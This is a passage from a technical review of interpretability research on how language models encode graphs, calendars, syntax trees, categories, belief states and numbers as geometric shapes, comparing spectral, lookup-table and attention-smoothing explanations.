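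Park and colleagues also found that the Dirichlet energy on the new graph fell in PCs 3 and 4 but not in PCs 1 and 2. This narrows the energy-minimization hypothesis, which concerns the whole representation. If each link in the new ring joins days three places apart in the calendar, the calendar circle is the roughest wave on the new graph, with a Laplacian eigenvalue of 3.80, compared with 0.75 for the smoothest pair. A model that minimized the energy of the whole representation would shrink the calendar circle first, but the circle remained the largest source of variance.

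The same assumption makes it uncertain where the new ring came from. On a ring that links days three apart, the smoothest wave is the one that goes twice round the ordinary week, because moving three days ahead advances it by six sevenths of a turn, the same as moving it back by one seventh. The co-occurrence theory already places this twice-a-week wave in PCs 3 and 4. If co-occurrence falls by a factor of e over half a week, the wave has about a third of the variance of the calendar circle. Karkada and colleagues see the equivalent wave in the months, whose first three PCs trace a saddle shape. A plot of PCs 3 and 4 could therefore show the new ring before the model had read any of the pairs.

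The falling energy suggests that the prompt changed these components, although uniform shrinking would also lower the energy. Plotting the same components for an ordinary prompt would resolve this, as would testing a ring that links days two places apart. The smoothest wave on that ring completes three cycles over the week, and the co-occurrence theory ranks that wave last. A prompt can also describe two new graphs at once, like the grid and ring mixtures that *Belief or Circuitry?* examines.

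### Choosing components after seeing the plot

These cases show that a graph can be present without being in the first two PCs, so checking later PCs is sensible, but it also gives the analyst more chances to find a ring by luck. Park and colleagues used PCs 2 and 3 for the ring in Llama-3.2-1B, and they also chose layers to suit the result. For the grids and hexagonal lattices in other models they plotted the last layer, but for the rings they plotted a different layer in each model. The cosines they report for the ring come from layer 10, which they describe as a layer "in which the ring is observed", while those for the other two graphs come from the last layer.

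The risk of finding a ring by chance depends strongly on the number of items. Seven points scattered at random around a centre can fall in 360 circular orders, ignoring direction, so a random plot has a 1 in 360 chance of showing the right one. Seven items have six PCs, so plotting every pair of PCs in each of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers gives 480 plots. If the plots were independent, an analyst would expect one or two of them to show the right ring by chance. Neighbouring layers are very similar, so the effective number of independent plots is lower, but the risk is still real. Ten points have 181,440 circular orders, so a search through all 1,152 plots (36 PC pairs in 32 layers) would produce a false ring less than 1% of the time. Accepting plots that are only roughly in order raises the chance in both cases.

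A measure of overlap between planes has the same weakness. If the first two PCs hold the calendar circle exactly, only four dimensions remain for the other differences between the seven days. A random plane in those four dimensions has an average overlap of 0.5 with the plane of any given ring there. Park and colleagues' weekday plot used the next two components in order, which is a mild form of selection. They could have removed the selection by choosing the layer and components on one random arrangement of the words and measuring the match on other arrangements.

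### More features than dimensions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which researchers call superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature partly activates others. In earlier toy models, the features were rare and mostly unrelated, so training pushed their directions as far apart as possible. When a network represents the months as a circle, however, neighbouring months point in similar directions and interfere strongly.

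In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue that the circle arises because neighbouring months also tend to occur together. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on lists of zeros and ones showing which words occur in a passage. The network multiplies each list x by a weight matrix W to get m numbers, then reconstructs x as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where b is a learned offset and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is one word's vector.

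Without the ReLU, the best WᵀW is the projection onto the m leading PCs of the data, so in the spectral formula f is 1 for the m leading eigenvectors and 0 for the rest. For twelve month features with the correlations of a ring and m = 2, each month supplies only a sixth of its own reconstruction. The rest comes from interference, which is useful here because the interfering months occur in the same passage. With m = 4, the waves with one and two cycles have equal weight. At m = 12, every eigenvector has weight 1, so the vectors are orthogonal and the ring is gone.

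The version with the ReLU behaves like this only when space is tight:

- With m below 6, it learned the same circular structure as the linear version.
- With m from 6 to 10, it placed the features in pairs that point in opposite directions, and the ReLU removed the negative interference within each pair.
- With m near 12, the vectors became orthogonal.

The paired layout can still contain the smooth eigenvectors. If each month shares an axis with the month six places away, the yearly wave and the waves with three and five cycles per year each have a third of the variance, so the yearly wave need not come first in PCA.

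A circle can persist even when more dimensions are available, because weight decay favours it. The projection needs a total squared weight of m, while giving every feature its own recoverable direction needs about one unit per feature. On real text, a ReLU autoencoder with 10,000 words and m = 1,000 placed the months on a circle, and a linear decoder recovered them with 98% of the variance explained. Clusters of related words were distinct at m = 200 and weaker at m = 800. Adding weight decay made them distinct again.

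Different concepts lose their geometry at different widths. As the width m grew, the months became nearly orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals still formed an ordered shape. The graph of the months and its eigenvectors had not changed. This agrees with the deletion experiment of Karkada and colleagues, in which the circle also depended on a limited number of dimensions. The nearly orthogonal months resemble the lookup storage that can replace geometry in networks that memorize a graph.

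A network can also produce a recognizable shape while representing individual items poorly. Prieto and colleagues found that even words for which the autoencoder explained less than 30% of the variance fell into sensible clusters, because it had projected them onto directions shared with related words.

Their explanation covers only shapes that come from correlations in the data. They also trained networks to add numbers modulo 113 and to judge the relative position of pairs of US cities. The inputs had no correlations that could produce a circle or a map, but both appeared because the tasks required sines and cosines or map coordinates. When the team kept only those directions and replaced the rest of the embedding with its mean, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% on addition and from 98% to 93% on the map task. Removing those directions instead reduced accuracy to 3% and 22%. The networks represent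 this geometry because they use it in the computation, not because it ranks high in the input statistics.

### Whether concepts lie in high-variance directions

PCA is a good way to find a concept only if important features have high variance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned two yes-or-no classifications of the same inputs, one based on a simple linear rule and the other on a highly nonlinear rule, and classified new inputs perfectly by both. In the layer just before the output, the linear feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear one for only about 5%, so the leading PCs showed clear clusters only for the linear feature. Training on the nonlinear feature first narrowed the gap, which suggests that features learned early take up more of the variance. In the shuffled week, the order learned in training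 likewise had more variance than the order learned from the prompt.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, studied 27 concepts in 17 language models. They defined each concept by pairs of words, such as a country and its capital or a verb and its past tense, and averaged the difference between the two words' final-layer activations. They compared the resulting direction with the unembedding matrix, which converts a model's last activation into a score for each possible next token. The eigenvectors of its second-moment matrix, ordered from largest to smallest eigenvalue, run from high-variance to low-variance directions.

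Their main measure goes down this list of eigenvectors and tracks two running totals, the share of the table's variance and the share of the concept vector's squared length. The score is negative if the concept's share lags behind the variance share, which they call anti-concentration. It averaged −0.282 and was negative in all 17 models. Zero is the wrong baseline, though, because random vectors also score below zero. A random vector has about 10% of its squared length in the first 10% of the eigenvectors, which hold at least 27% of the variance in these models. In the nine Qwen models, random vectors scored between −0.16 and −0.21.

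A fairer measure is the share of the variance already covered when the concept's running total reaches half. This share averaged 0.926 for concepts and 0.758 for random vectors. It was clearly higher for concepts in 14 models, about the same for both in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and lower for concepts in OLMoE (0.620, against 0.736 for random vectors).

Subtracting one word's activation from another's cancels what they share, which could push the difference towards low-variance directions. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with two methods that don't use subtraction. Features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many rarely active parts, scored between −0.19 and −0.28 in three models. Linear classifiers scored −0.167 in Llama-3.2-3B and −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. Random vectors in Qwen2.5-3B scored −0.175, so the classifier result there is very close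 to chance, although the team reports it as highly significant.

Grammar may be one of the features that fill the high-variance directions. In six of eight models, classifiers predicted a word's part of speech better from the top 10% of the eigenvectors than from the bottom 10%, but by only 2 to 5 percentage points. The other two, both Qwen 2.5 models, showed the opposite. The rows of the unembedding matrix also follow a different pattern. In the four models tested, differences between the rows for concept pairs leaned towards the high-variance directions, with scores from 0.05 to 0.10, while random pairs of rows scored around −0.10.

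These results weaken the assumption that concepts have high variance, but they do not directly predict where a ring will appear in a PCA plot. The eigenvectors come from the unembedding matrix, and activations can vary a lot in a direction where the rows of that matrix vary little. The concepts are also contrasts between two words, with no rings or grids among them. PCA on the mean activations of the twelve months captures only differences between months, so the circle can take the first two PCs even if it lies in low-variance directions of the model as a whole. PCA on a large mixture of ordinary text also captures variance from many other features, so a small circle could appear hundreds of components later.

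## Representations that encode a graph in another way

A small circle obscured by larger features still fits the spectral account. Some networks represent a graph in a way the account does not describe, but this difference needs a careful definition because combinations of Laplacian eigenvectors can express any set of vectors.

### What "non-spectral" can mean

A graph with n nodes has n Laplacian eigenvectors at right angles to one another, so every list of n numbers is a weighted sum of them. It is therefore no evidence for the spectral account that a representation "decomposes into Laplacian eigenvectors". The Gram matrix is more informative. Its full expansion is

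G = sum over k and l of Bₖₗ zₖzₗᵀ, where Bₖₗ = zₖᵀGzₗ

The spectral formula has only the terms with k = l. With a suitable choice of axes inside each tied eigenspace, the cross terms (k ≠ l) vanish exactly when the Gram matrix G commutes with L, so that GL = LG. A representation is non-spectral with respect to L if its Gram matrix does not commute with L.

If the foods on the six-node ring are the words at the even nodes, the food pattern follows the alternating eigenvector. Adding it to the hexagon changes only that eigenvector's weight in G, so G still commutes with L. If the foods are instead at three consecutive nodes, the food pattern lies mostly in the hexagon's plane and partly along the alternating eigenvector. Adding it creates cross terms between eigenvectors with different eigenvalues, so G no longer commutes with L.

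Noise creates some cross terms in any real network, so it is more useful to measure their share of the squared entries of B. The matrix also has to be fixed in advance, because every Gram matrix commutes with itself. The choice of matrix can change the result. On the four-by-four grid, the table A² commutes with A but not with L.

In a weaker departure, the cross terms stay at zero but the weights f do not fall as the eigenvalue rises. For example, in a zigzag layout on a ring, the roughest eigenvector has the largest weight. The graph's eigenvectors still describe the representation, and only the claim about smoothness fails.

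### Lookup tables

The extreme case of the weaker departure is a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues write the score that such a model gives to node v as the successor of node u as

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where W = sum over edges (a, b) of Φ(a)Φ(b)ᵀ

Here Φ(u) is the vector of node u. The vectors are random or orthogonal and contain no information about the graph. On the six-node ring, with orthogonal vectors of length one, the score is 1 for the two neighbours of u and 0 for every other node.

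The Gram matrix of these vectors is the identity, which commutes with the Laplacian of every graph on the same nodes. W encodes the ring's eigenvectors instead. If z is an eigenvector of A, then Σᵢ z(i)Φ(i) is an eigenvector of W with the same eigenvalue. An analyst could therefore draw the ring from W, but PCA on the node vectors would show six equally distant points.

In the next layer, W maps Φ(u) to the sum of the vectors of u's neighbours, and the Gram matrix of these sums is A². On the ring, this puts nodes two steps apart close together and makes the alternating vector the first PC. Even a model that stores edges purely by lookup would therefore have graph structure in its activations after the lookup, in the form of the shared-successor graph.

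Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared the two kinds of storage by freezing the node vectors at their random starting values and training a single layer between them. On all of their small graphs, and in several architectures, this restricted model still fitted every edge, so limited capacity cannot explain why the unrestricted models learn a geometric layout. Speed does not explain it either. In wide models on a small path-star graph (a tree in which several paths of equal length leave one root), a lookup table formed after two steps of gradient descent, while a geometric layout took about 100. They also calculate that for sparse graphs such as cycles, a lookup table is at most twice as large as a geometry, measured in bits or by the size of the weights. They leave open why the models learn the geometry instead.

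In another experiment, the team trained transformers on the edges of path-star graphs with up to 50,000 nodes, and on the first step from the root towards 75% of the leaves. The transformers then had to name the first step towards each remaining leaf. With a lookup table, a model would have to trace the whole path back one edge at a time, and models with frozen vectors failed to learn the task. In the geometric layout, all the nodes on a path have similar vectors, so a model only needs to find the root's neighbour closest to the leaf. Unrestricted transformers reached accuracies of up to 100%.

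The team conjectures that transformers mix the two forms. If they do, and the lookup part is orthogonal to the geometric part, the lookup part adds the same constant to every weight. The eigenvectors and their order stay the same, and only the shares of variance change. On the six-node ring with f(λ) = 1/λ, a lookup part with as much variance in each direction as the hexagon has in each of its two directions would reduce the hexagon's share from 69% to 51%.

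Vectors can also encode facts without producing a layout. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer that memorizes random one-to-one matchings between subjects and attributes, with one matching for each relation. Each subject's vector is a sum of its attributes' vectors, and the next layer selects the requested attribute. When the team froze that layer and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the model answered correctly for entirely new matchings, so the facts were in the vectors. But no two subjects share an attribute under the same relation, so if the attribute vectors are nearly orthogonal and differ between relations, the subjects are about equally far apart, as in a lookup table.

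### Trees and squared distances

A parse tree links each word of a sentence to the word it depends on grammatically. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) looked for a linear map of a model's word vectors that makes the squared distance between two words equal the number of edges between them in the tree. They found good approximations in ELMo and BERT, two early language models, but not in baseline representations. The result is not stated in terms of eigenvectors, but because the map is fitted to squared distances, an exact fit would make the principal components of the mapped word vectors the Laplacian eigenvectors of the tree.

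To see this, let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 at node i and zeros elsewhere, and let x solve Lx = eᵢ − eⱼ. The solution falls by 1 with every edge on the path from i to j, and each side branch keeps the value of the node where it leaves the path. The differences between a node and its neighbours then add up to 1 at node i, −1 at node j, and 0 everywhere else. So xᵢ − xⱼ is the path length d(i, j).

The pseudoinverse L⁺ has the same eigenvectors as L, with 1/λ in place of each nonzero eigenvalue λ and zero for the constant vector. Applying it to eᵢ − eⱼ gives x, apart from a constant, so

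L⁺ᵢᵢ + L⁺ⱼⱼ − 2L⁺ᵢⱼ = (eᵢ − eⱼ)ᵀL⁺(eᵢ − eⱼ) = d(i, j)

The left-hand side is the squared distance between i and j when the Gram matrix is L⁺. Squared distances determine a Gram matrix completely once the mean is zero. Any exact fit therefore has

G = L⁺ = sum over nonconstant eigenvectors of (1/λₖ) zₖzₖᵀ

This is the spectral formula with f(λ) = 1/λ and no cutoff. All n − 1 nonconstant eigenvectors have positive weight, so an exact fit needs n − 1 dimensions, and a two-dimensional plot shows only part of a tree with more than three words. For three words in a chain, the points form a right triangle with the middle word at the right angle. The nonzero Laplacian eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so the weights are 1 and 1/3, and the first two PCs have 75% and 25% of the variance.

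A simple way to construct the same shape is to place the root at the origin, give every edge its own unit vector at right angles to all the others, and make each word's vector the sum of the edge vectors on its path from the root. The squared distance between two words then equals the number of edges on the path between them.

It is harder to establish how closely real activations follow the 1/λ rule, because the usual score does not test it. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) describes the current practice as mapping the activations to 64 dimensions, connecting the words by a minimum spanning tree (the set of links with the smallest total distance that joins them all), and counting how many links match the true parse. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) points out that the order of the distances is enough to recover the tree. For example, a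 Gram matrix with entries qᵈ, where d is the path length and q is between 0 and 1, gives squared distances of 2(1 − qᵈ). These distances increase with d, so they give the same spanning tree, but the weights on the eigenvectors are quite different from those under the 1/λ rule. A high score therefore shows that a linear map can recover the tree, but not that the weights follow the rule.

A plain Laplacian also omits the type and direction of each grammatical link, as does the structural probe. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) makes this objection to the probe and proposes an extension, the Polar Probe, in which the length of the difference between two words' vectors encodes whether the words are linked, and its direction encodes the type of link. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the Polar Probe's output as a labelled and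 directed tree.

The two codes conflict if both are exact. In an exact tree-distance fit, all edges are at right angles. If two links of the same type point the same way, the ends of a chain of two such links are at a squared distance of 4, but the path length is 2. Two sentences with the same tree but different link types would then have different Gram matrices, and no function of the unlabelled Laplacian could produce both. To the extent that models give links of the same type the same direction, their syntax geometry is non-spectral in the strong sense, at least for that graph.

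### Categories as simplexes

Trees also describe categories, since a robin is a bird and a bird is an animal. Kiho Park, Choe, Jiang and Veitch (a different team from the Park and colleagues who ran the graph-tracing experiments) proposed that language models represent a category as a simplex, with one corner for each member. A simplex is the simplest shape with a given number of corners, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. They reasoned that changing "bird" to "fish" in a model's activations should change the kind of animal without changing the probability of being an animal. The vector that separates birds from other animals should therefore be at right angles to the vector for animals.

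In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), other researchers found similar shapes among the directions for individual languages in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Three Germanic languages formed a triangle and four formed a tetrahedron, both roughly at right angles to the direction for the Germanic family. The shape itself is weak evidence, because any three points that are not on a line form a triangle. The right angle is more informative. The distances between the languages also reflected how similar they are, whereas the distances in a regular simplex would all be equal.

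A regular simplex has many possible causes. A lookup table has this layout, and the spectral account predicts it for a complete graph. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) mentions another cause, neural collapse, in which the final layer of a classification network moves each class to a corner of a simplex.

The tree construction with one direction per edge reproduces the simplex account exactly. Each child equals its parent plus a new direction orthogonal to the parent's vector, and any two children of the same parent are a squared distance of 2 apart. Once the mean is removed, the Gram matrix of this layout is L⁺. In the ideal case, the simplex and spectral accounts describe the same shape but give different causes for it.

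In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart argue that text statistics cause this geometry. They found that word co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with tree distance in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns by "is a" relations. If co-occurrence depends only on this distance, swapping the two branches below any node of a binary tree leaves the co-occurrence matrix M* unchanged. Some of its eigenvectors then have the same value at all nodes of equal depth. Each of the others has opposite signs on the two branches below one node and is zero everywhere else, because the contributions from the two branches cancel there.

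They also prove that the leading split of a larger subtree has an eigenvalue at least as large as that of a smaller subtree's leading split. Broad divisions, such as plants versus animals, therefore appear in earlier principal components than narrow ones, such as birds versus fish. Splits at the same level share one eigenvalue, so PCA can mix them.

To test the theory, they sampled 15-word binary trees from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each root word, and compared whole eigenspaces of the predicted and actual Gram matrices. The match was well above a shuffled-word baseline, both in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors. They also repeated the orthogonality test that supports the simplex account, on Gemma and on vectors computed from the exponential formula alone. In both, the difference between a child's vector and its parent's was nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal to the parent's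 vector. With randomly chosen parents, it was clearly not orthogonal.

This weakens the case for a functional cause, since the same near-orthogonality appears in vectors that nobody trained to support interventions. It does not rule out such a cause in language models, because the theory covers word embeddings, and Nava and Wyart list the training of transformers as an open problem. They also excluded words with several meanings, whose meanings a language model must separate by context.

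This geometry follows the eigenvectors of M* by construction, but it deviates slightly from those of the tree's Laplacian. A seven-word tree shows this, in which "organism" has the children "plant" and "animal", with "flower" and "tree" below "plant" and "bird" and "fish" below "animal". Nava and Wyart fitted a decay for organisms in which co-occurrence falls by a factor of 3.4 with each step.

| Property of the first PC | Laplacian, f(λ) = 1/λ | Exponential co-occurrence |
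|---|---|---|
| Groups it separates | plants and animals | plants and animals |
| Share of the variance | 54% | 26% |
| Position of "flower" relative to "plant" | 37% farther out | 13% closer in |

The two versions of this PC have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so comparing eigenvectors alone would hardly distinguish them. They agree fully only when co-occurrence decays slowly. Then 1 − qᵈ is close to (1 − q)d, the squared distances become proportional to path length, and the exponential geometry becomes the exact tree fit.

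### Belief states

In all of these cases, each item has one vector, but a language model's activations also depend on the context. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) predicted how the activations for whole contexts are arranged. The data came from hidden Markov models (HMMs), which move at random among a few hidden states and emit a token with each move. Someone who sees only the tokens can at best assign a probability to each hidden state, and this list of probabilities is called the belief state. With three hidden states, the belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state.

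In the process called Mess3, the chance of moving to each of the other two states is x. On arrival, a state emits its own token with probability α and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2. To update the belief, an observer applies the transition probabilities, multiplies each state's probability by the chance that it emits the observed token, and rescales the result to add up to 1. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the beliefs develop like this:

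| Tokens seen | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| A, A | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| A, B | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

Each token maps the whole triangle into a smaller, distorted copy nearer to one corner. Repeating this for every possible sequence produces copies within copies, which form a fractal for suitable settings. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the contexts, the same procedure sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the regression alone did not produce the fractal.

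The transition graph of the hidden states cannot predict this pattern. It joins every pair of states with weight x, so the spectral account gives an equilateral triangle for the three states, which matches the corners. But the pattern depends on α, which does not affect the graph or its eigenvectors. If α = 1/3, the tokens carry no information and every context stays in the centre. If α = 1, each token reveals the state and every context sits at a corner.

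One could instead use Zhang's graph, which links contexts by the similarity of their next-word predictions. This would work for Mess3, because the next-token probabilities are a linear function of the beliefs. It fails for RRXOR, a process that emits two random bits and then their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the two bits differ. RRXOR has 36 belief states, and many of them lead to the same next-token probabilities. The distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-token predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The researchers had to combine the activations of all layers to see this, since the final layer can discard distinctions that no longer affect the next token. A graph weighted by similarity of beliefs would reproduce the geometry, but building it requires the belief states, so the eigenvectors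 would add nothing to the prediction.

Bayes' rule determines the shape of the belief pattern, but the eigenvalues of the transition matrix, 1 and 1 − 3x (twice), determine how quickly evidence fades as the network computes the beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 gives a token n places back an attention weight proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ. For x = 0.15, the weight falls by 45% with every step. After attention, the activations form a different fractal, which the team derived from the equations, and the next part of the network transforms it into the belief pattern. If x is greater than 1/3, the repeated eigenvalue is negative and the weights should alternate in sign. One head cannot produce this alternation because attention weights cannot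 be negative, but the team observed that two heads together can.

The pattern also appears in large pretrained models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 HMMs, most of them designed for the study. As in graph tracing, the models had to infer the process from the prompt. Linear probes recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, and moving the activations to an unrelated belief made the predictions much worse. The team chose processes that the models could predict well, so these R² values describe favourable cases. The models' predictions were less accurate than their activations would allow. In Qwen3.5-9B, they typically matched those of a predictor that uses only the last three to five tokens.

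The evidence for ordinary text is more limited. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained model for simplexes of this kind and found only one cluster of features that passed both a prediction test and an intervention test.

Belief geometry arranges contexts and concept geometry arranges the states themselves, so the two can coexist. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) made this distinction in an experiment with eight unrelated features of Gemma 2 2B. Jerpelea amplified one feature at a time while the model wrote text. At each token, the active feature stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbour on a ring of eight. A new 110-million-parameter transformer trained on the text tracked the probabilities of the eight states moderately well (R² of 0.49).

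He then averaged the new model's activations for each state. The first two PCs showed a ring in the right order. Most of that ring was an artefact, because shortly after a switch the activations still contain traces of the previous state, which is always a neighbour. When he used only the tokens before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the leading PCs. A cosine and sine fitted in ring order still explained 38% of the variance between the averages, more than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The average over all orders must be 2/7, or 29%, since eight points span seven dimensions and the cosine and sine cover two. Two control models showed no preference for the true order. The spectral prediction therefore holds for the states, but only as a weak component of a layout that mostly reflects something else.

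### Numbers and cyclic concepts

The obvious graph for whole numbers links each number to the next. The co-occurrence theory of Karkada and colleagues predicts a smooth curve for such a number line. Language models also have features that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found these periods in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including transformers, other architectures and classical word embeddings.

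Their method applies a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, which measures the weight of each eigenvector of a ring of 1,000 numbers. On that ring, a wave with period T has the eigenvalue 2 − 2cos(2π/T). This is 0.38 for period 10, 1.38 for period 5 and 4 for period 2, the largest possible value. If the weights fell steadily as the eigenvalue increased, there would be no spikes at these periods, and period 2 would have the smallest weight.

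A graph built from digits does better. It links two numbers if they differ in exactly one digit, with 7 written as 007. A pattern that depends only on the last digit and averages to zero has eigenvalue 10. Changing another digit leaves its value x the same, and the nine numbers that differ only in the last digit have values that add up to −x, so the Laplacian returns 9x − (−x) = 10x. Patterns that need two digits have eigenvalue 20 or mix eigenvalues 10 and 20, and patterns that vary in all three independently have 30. The smoothest non-constant eigenvectors are therefore functions of a single digit, which include waves of period 10, 5 and 2. However, waves of period 10/3 and 2.5 have the same eigenvalue, so the graph does not explain why 2, 5 and 10 dominate. Building the graph also requires knowing that the notation is decimal.

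The spikes themselves may not require a graph. Fu and colleagues found the same periods in the raw frequencies of numbers in text, where round numbers are more common. They also trained a model on text in which they replaced every number with a random one drawn from the overall frequencies. This destroyed all links between particular numbers and their contexts, but the spikes remained.

After the replacement, a linear classifier could no longer identify a number's last digit. It scored about 0 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 85 when the model had trained on normal text. An LSTM, an older type of network, also scored at chance after training on normal text, even though its spikes at period 10 were stronger than the transformer's. A representation can have these spikes without separating the digits. Suppose one direction has one value for multiples of 10 and another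 for all other numbers. Its Fourier transform has equal spikes at all five periods whose waves depend only on the last digit, but the direction does not separate a 3 from a 7. The spectrum includes only the k = l terms in the expansion of the Gram matrix, not the cross terms between waves. Here the cross terms are as large as the others, so G does not commute with the ring's Laplacian, even though its spectrum looks like that of a clean periodic code.

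The separable geometry depends on information about how numbers are used. Swapping numbers between texts while keeping their order within each sequence lowered the score from 85 to 29, and allowing only one number per sequence lowered it to 45. Architecture and training method also mattered.

Fu and colleagues also trained models only on addition and found that the results depended on the number base. With base 10, the models separated numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. With base 15, they did so for 3, 5 and 15. With base 16, the spikes fell at arbitrary periods and the classifiers failed. The team argues that this is because addition in base 10 or 15 splits into independent problems with smaller cycles, which is impossible for 16 because its only prime factor is 2. A digit graph can be drawn for base 16 just as for base 10, so a prediction based only on a graph of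 the notation would have been wrong.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 to February. It does this even though its representations of the months lie on a circle, where half a revolution from August would give the answer. The model computes the sum at layer 18, where the same 28 neurons do most of the computation for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. The circle of months is present in the activations for the word "August" throughout the network, but at the final word, where the answer forms, a circle of answers becomes visible only around layers 22 to 25.

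The team supported this by moving activations between prompts. When they transferred the relevant part of the layer-18 activations from a question about months to an addition problem, the model never named a month. In over 60% of cases it gave either the plain sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100. They also trained probes for periods such as 2, 5 and 10 on addition problems alone. Adjusting the activations along those probes changed the answers to questions about months, but the adjustments had to be ten times the normal size, which suggests that other features also contribute to the answer.

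No graph on the twelve months can predict the layer-18 features. Any eigenvector of such a graph gives each month one value, so 9 and 21, which both mean September, would have to get the same value. But the model's period-5 wave takes different values at 9 and 21, because twelve steps move it through 2.4 turns. To predict these features, the graph would need numbers as its nodes and would have to favour decimal periods. An analyst who started from the calendar would find the circle and confirm the spectral prediction for the month names, but would still have the wrong graph for the step in which the model works out the answer.

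## The dispute over graph tracing: energy minimization, smoothing by attention, or induction

When Llama-3.1-8B adds six months to August, the circle of months in its activations does not produce the answer. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of the grids and rings in graph tracing. They agree that after enough of a random walk, the model gives most of its probability to valid next words and its mean activations take the shape of the graph. They disagree about what produces that shape and whether the model uses it to predict the next word.

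Park and colleagues argue that the model finds the graph by minimizing energy and then predicts from it. Part of their evidence is that the Dirichlet energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb. But the same order would arise if one process quickly produced the graph's shape in the representations and a separate process learned to predict more slowly.

They also considered whether the model copies neighbours from its prompt. Their copying baseline scores 1 once a word has appeared in the prompt and 0 before that. If each of n words is equally likely at every step, the chance that a word has appeared after l steps is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)ˡ, which for 25 words is 98% at 100 steps. A stricter version requires two appearances. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve on a 25-node grid or a 50-node ring, and on hexagonal lattices it was generally lower than both. The accuracy rose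 slowly at first and then much faster.

This rules out a model that copies perfectly after one or two examples, but not one whose copying gets stronger with more examples. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats the word-grid task on other models. It marks the point where copying becomes possible on the accuracy curve, but does not treat that point as an upper limit on learning.

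### Smoothing by attention

Yang and Tanaka co-wrote the paper that proposed energy minimization, and Yang formulated its theory. In a later paper with Hu, they object that energy minimization doesn't explain why a language model would follow such a principle, and that the energy never reaches zero, although arrangements with zero energy are easy to find. They argue instead that the energy falls because attention layers average each word's vector with its neighbours' vectors, and repeated averaging gradually removes the rough patterns.

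Their proof takes the attention patterns as given. In a real transformer, each layer computes its attention from activations that earlier attention layers have already changed, which makes a direct analysis very difficult. Yang and colleagues instead assume that the attention in each layer is a weighted mixture of four patterns:

- attention to occurrences of the same word
- attention to occurrences of the word's neighbours in the graph
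- attention to all the words in the prompt
- attention to the first token, a common pattern called an attention sink

They also assume that, within each of the first three patterns, attention spreads over the words roughly in proportion to how often each has appeared.

Their first theorem is that, under these assumptions, the vectors at different occurrences of a word converge on a single vector for that word as the prompt gets longer. The remaining difference shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the position in the prompt.

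In the second theorem, which concerns depth, each layer replaces a word's vector with a mixture of that vector, a weighted average of its neighbours' vectors, and two terms that are the same for every word and so do not affect the differences between words. As the prompt length and then the number of layers grow without limit, the components outside a chosen group of leading eigenvectors become negligible compared with those inside it. The theorem allows feedforward networks between attention layers, provided that they do not amplify the rough patterns enough to cancel the averaging.

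This can happen quickly on the six-node ring. The matrix D⁻¹A, which averages over neighbours, has eigenvalues μ of 0.5 for the hexagon pair, −0.5 for the triangle pair and −1 for the alternating vector. If a layer puts 20% of its attention on the same word and 20% on neighbours, it multiplies each pattern by 0.2 + 0.2μ, which gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0. The size of the triangle pattern relative to the hexagon pattern therefore falls to a third of its previous value in one layer.

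Real transformers also have residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. The three factors then become 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0, and the triangle pattern loses only 15% per layer relative to the hexagon. Yang and colleagues note that residual connections slow the convergence. On a square grid or a ring with an even number of nodes, they also help the representations converge toward the right pattern, because averaging over neighbours alone would flip the sign of the alternating pattern at every layer without ever shrinking it.

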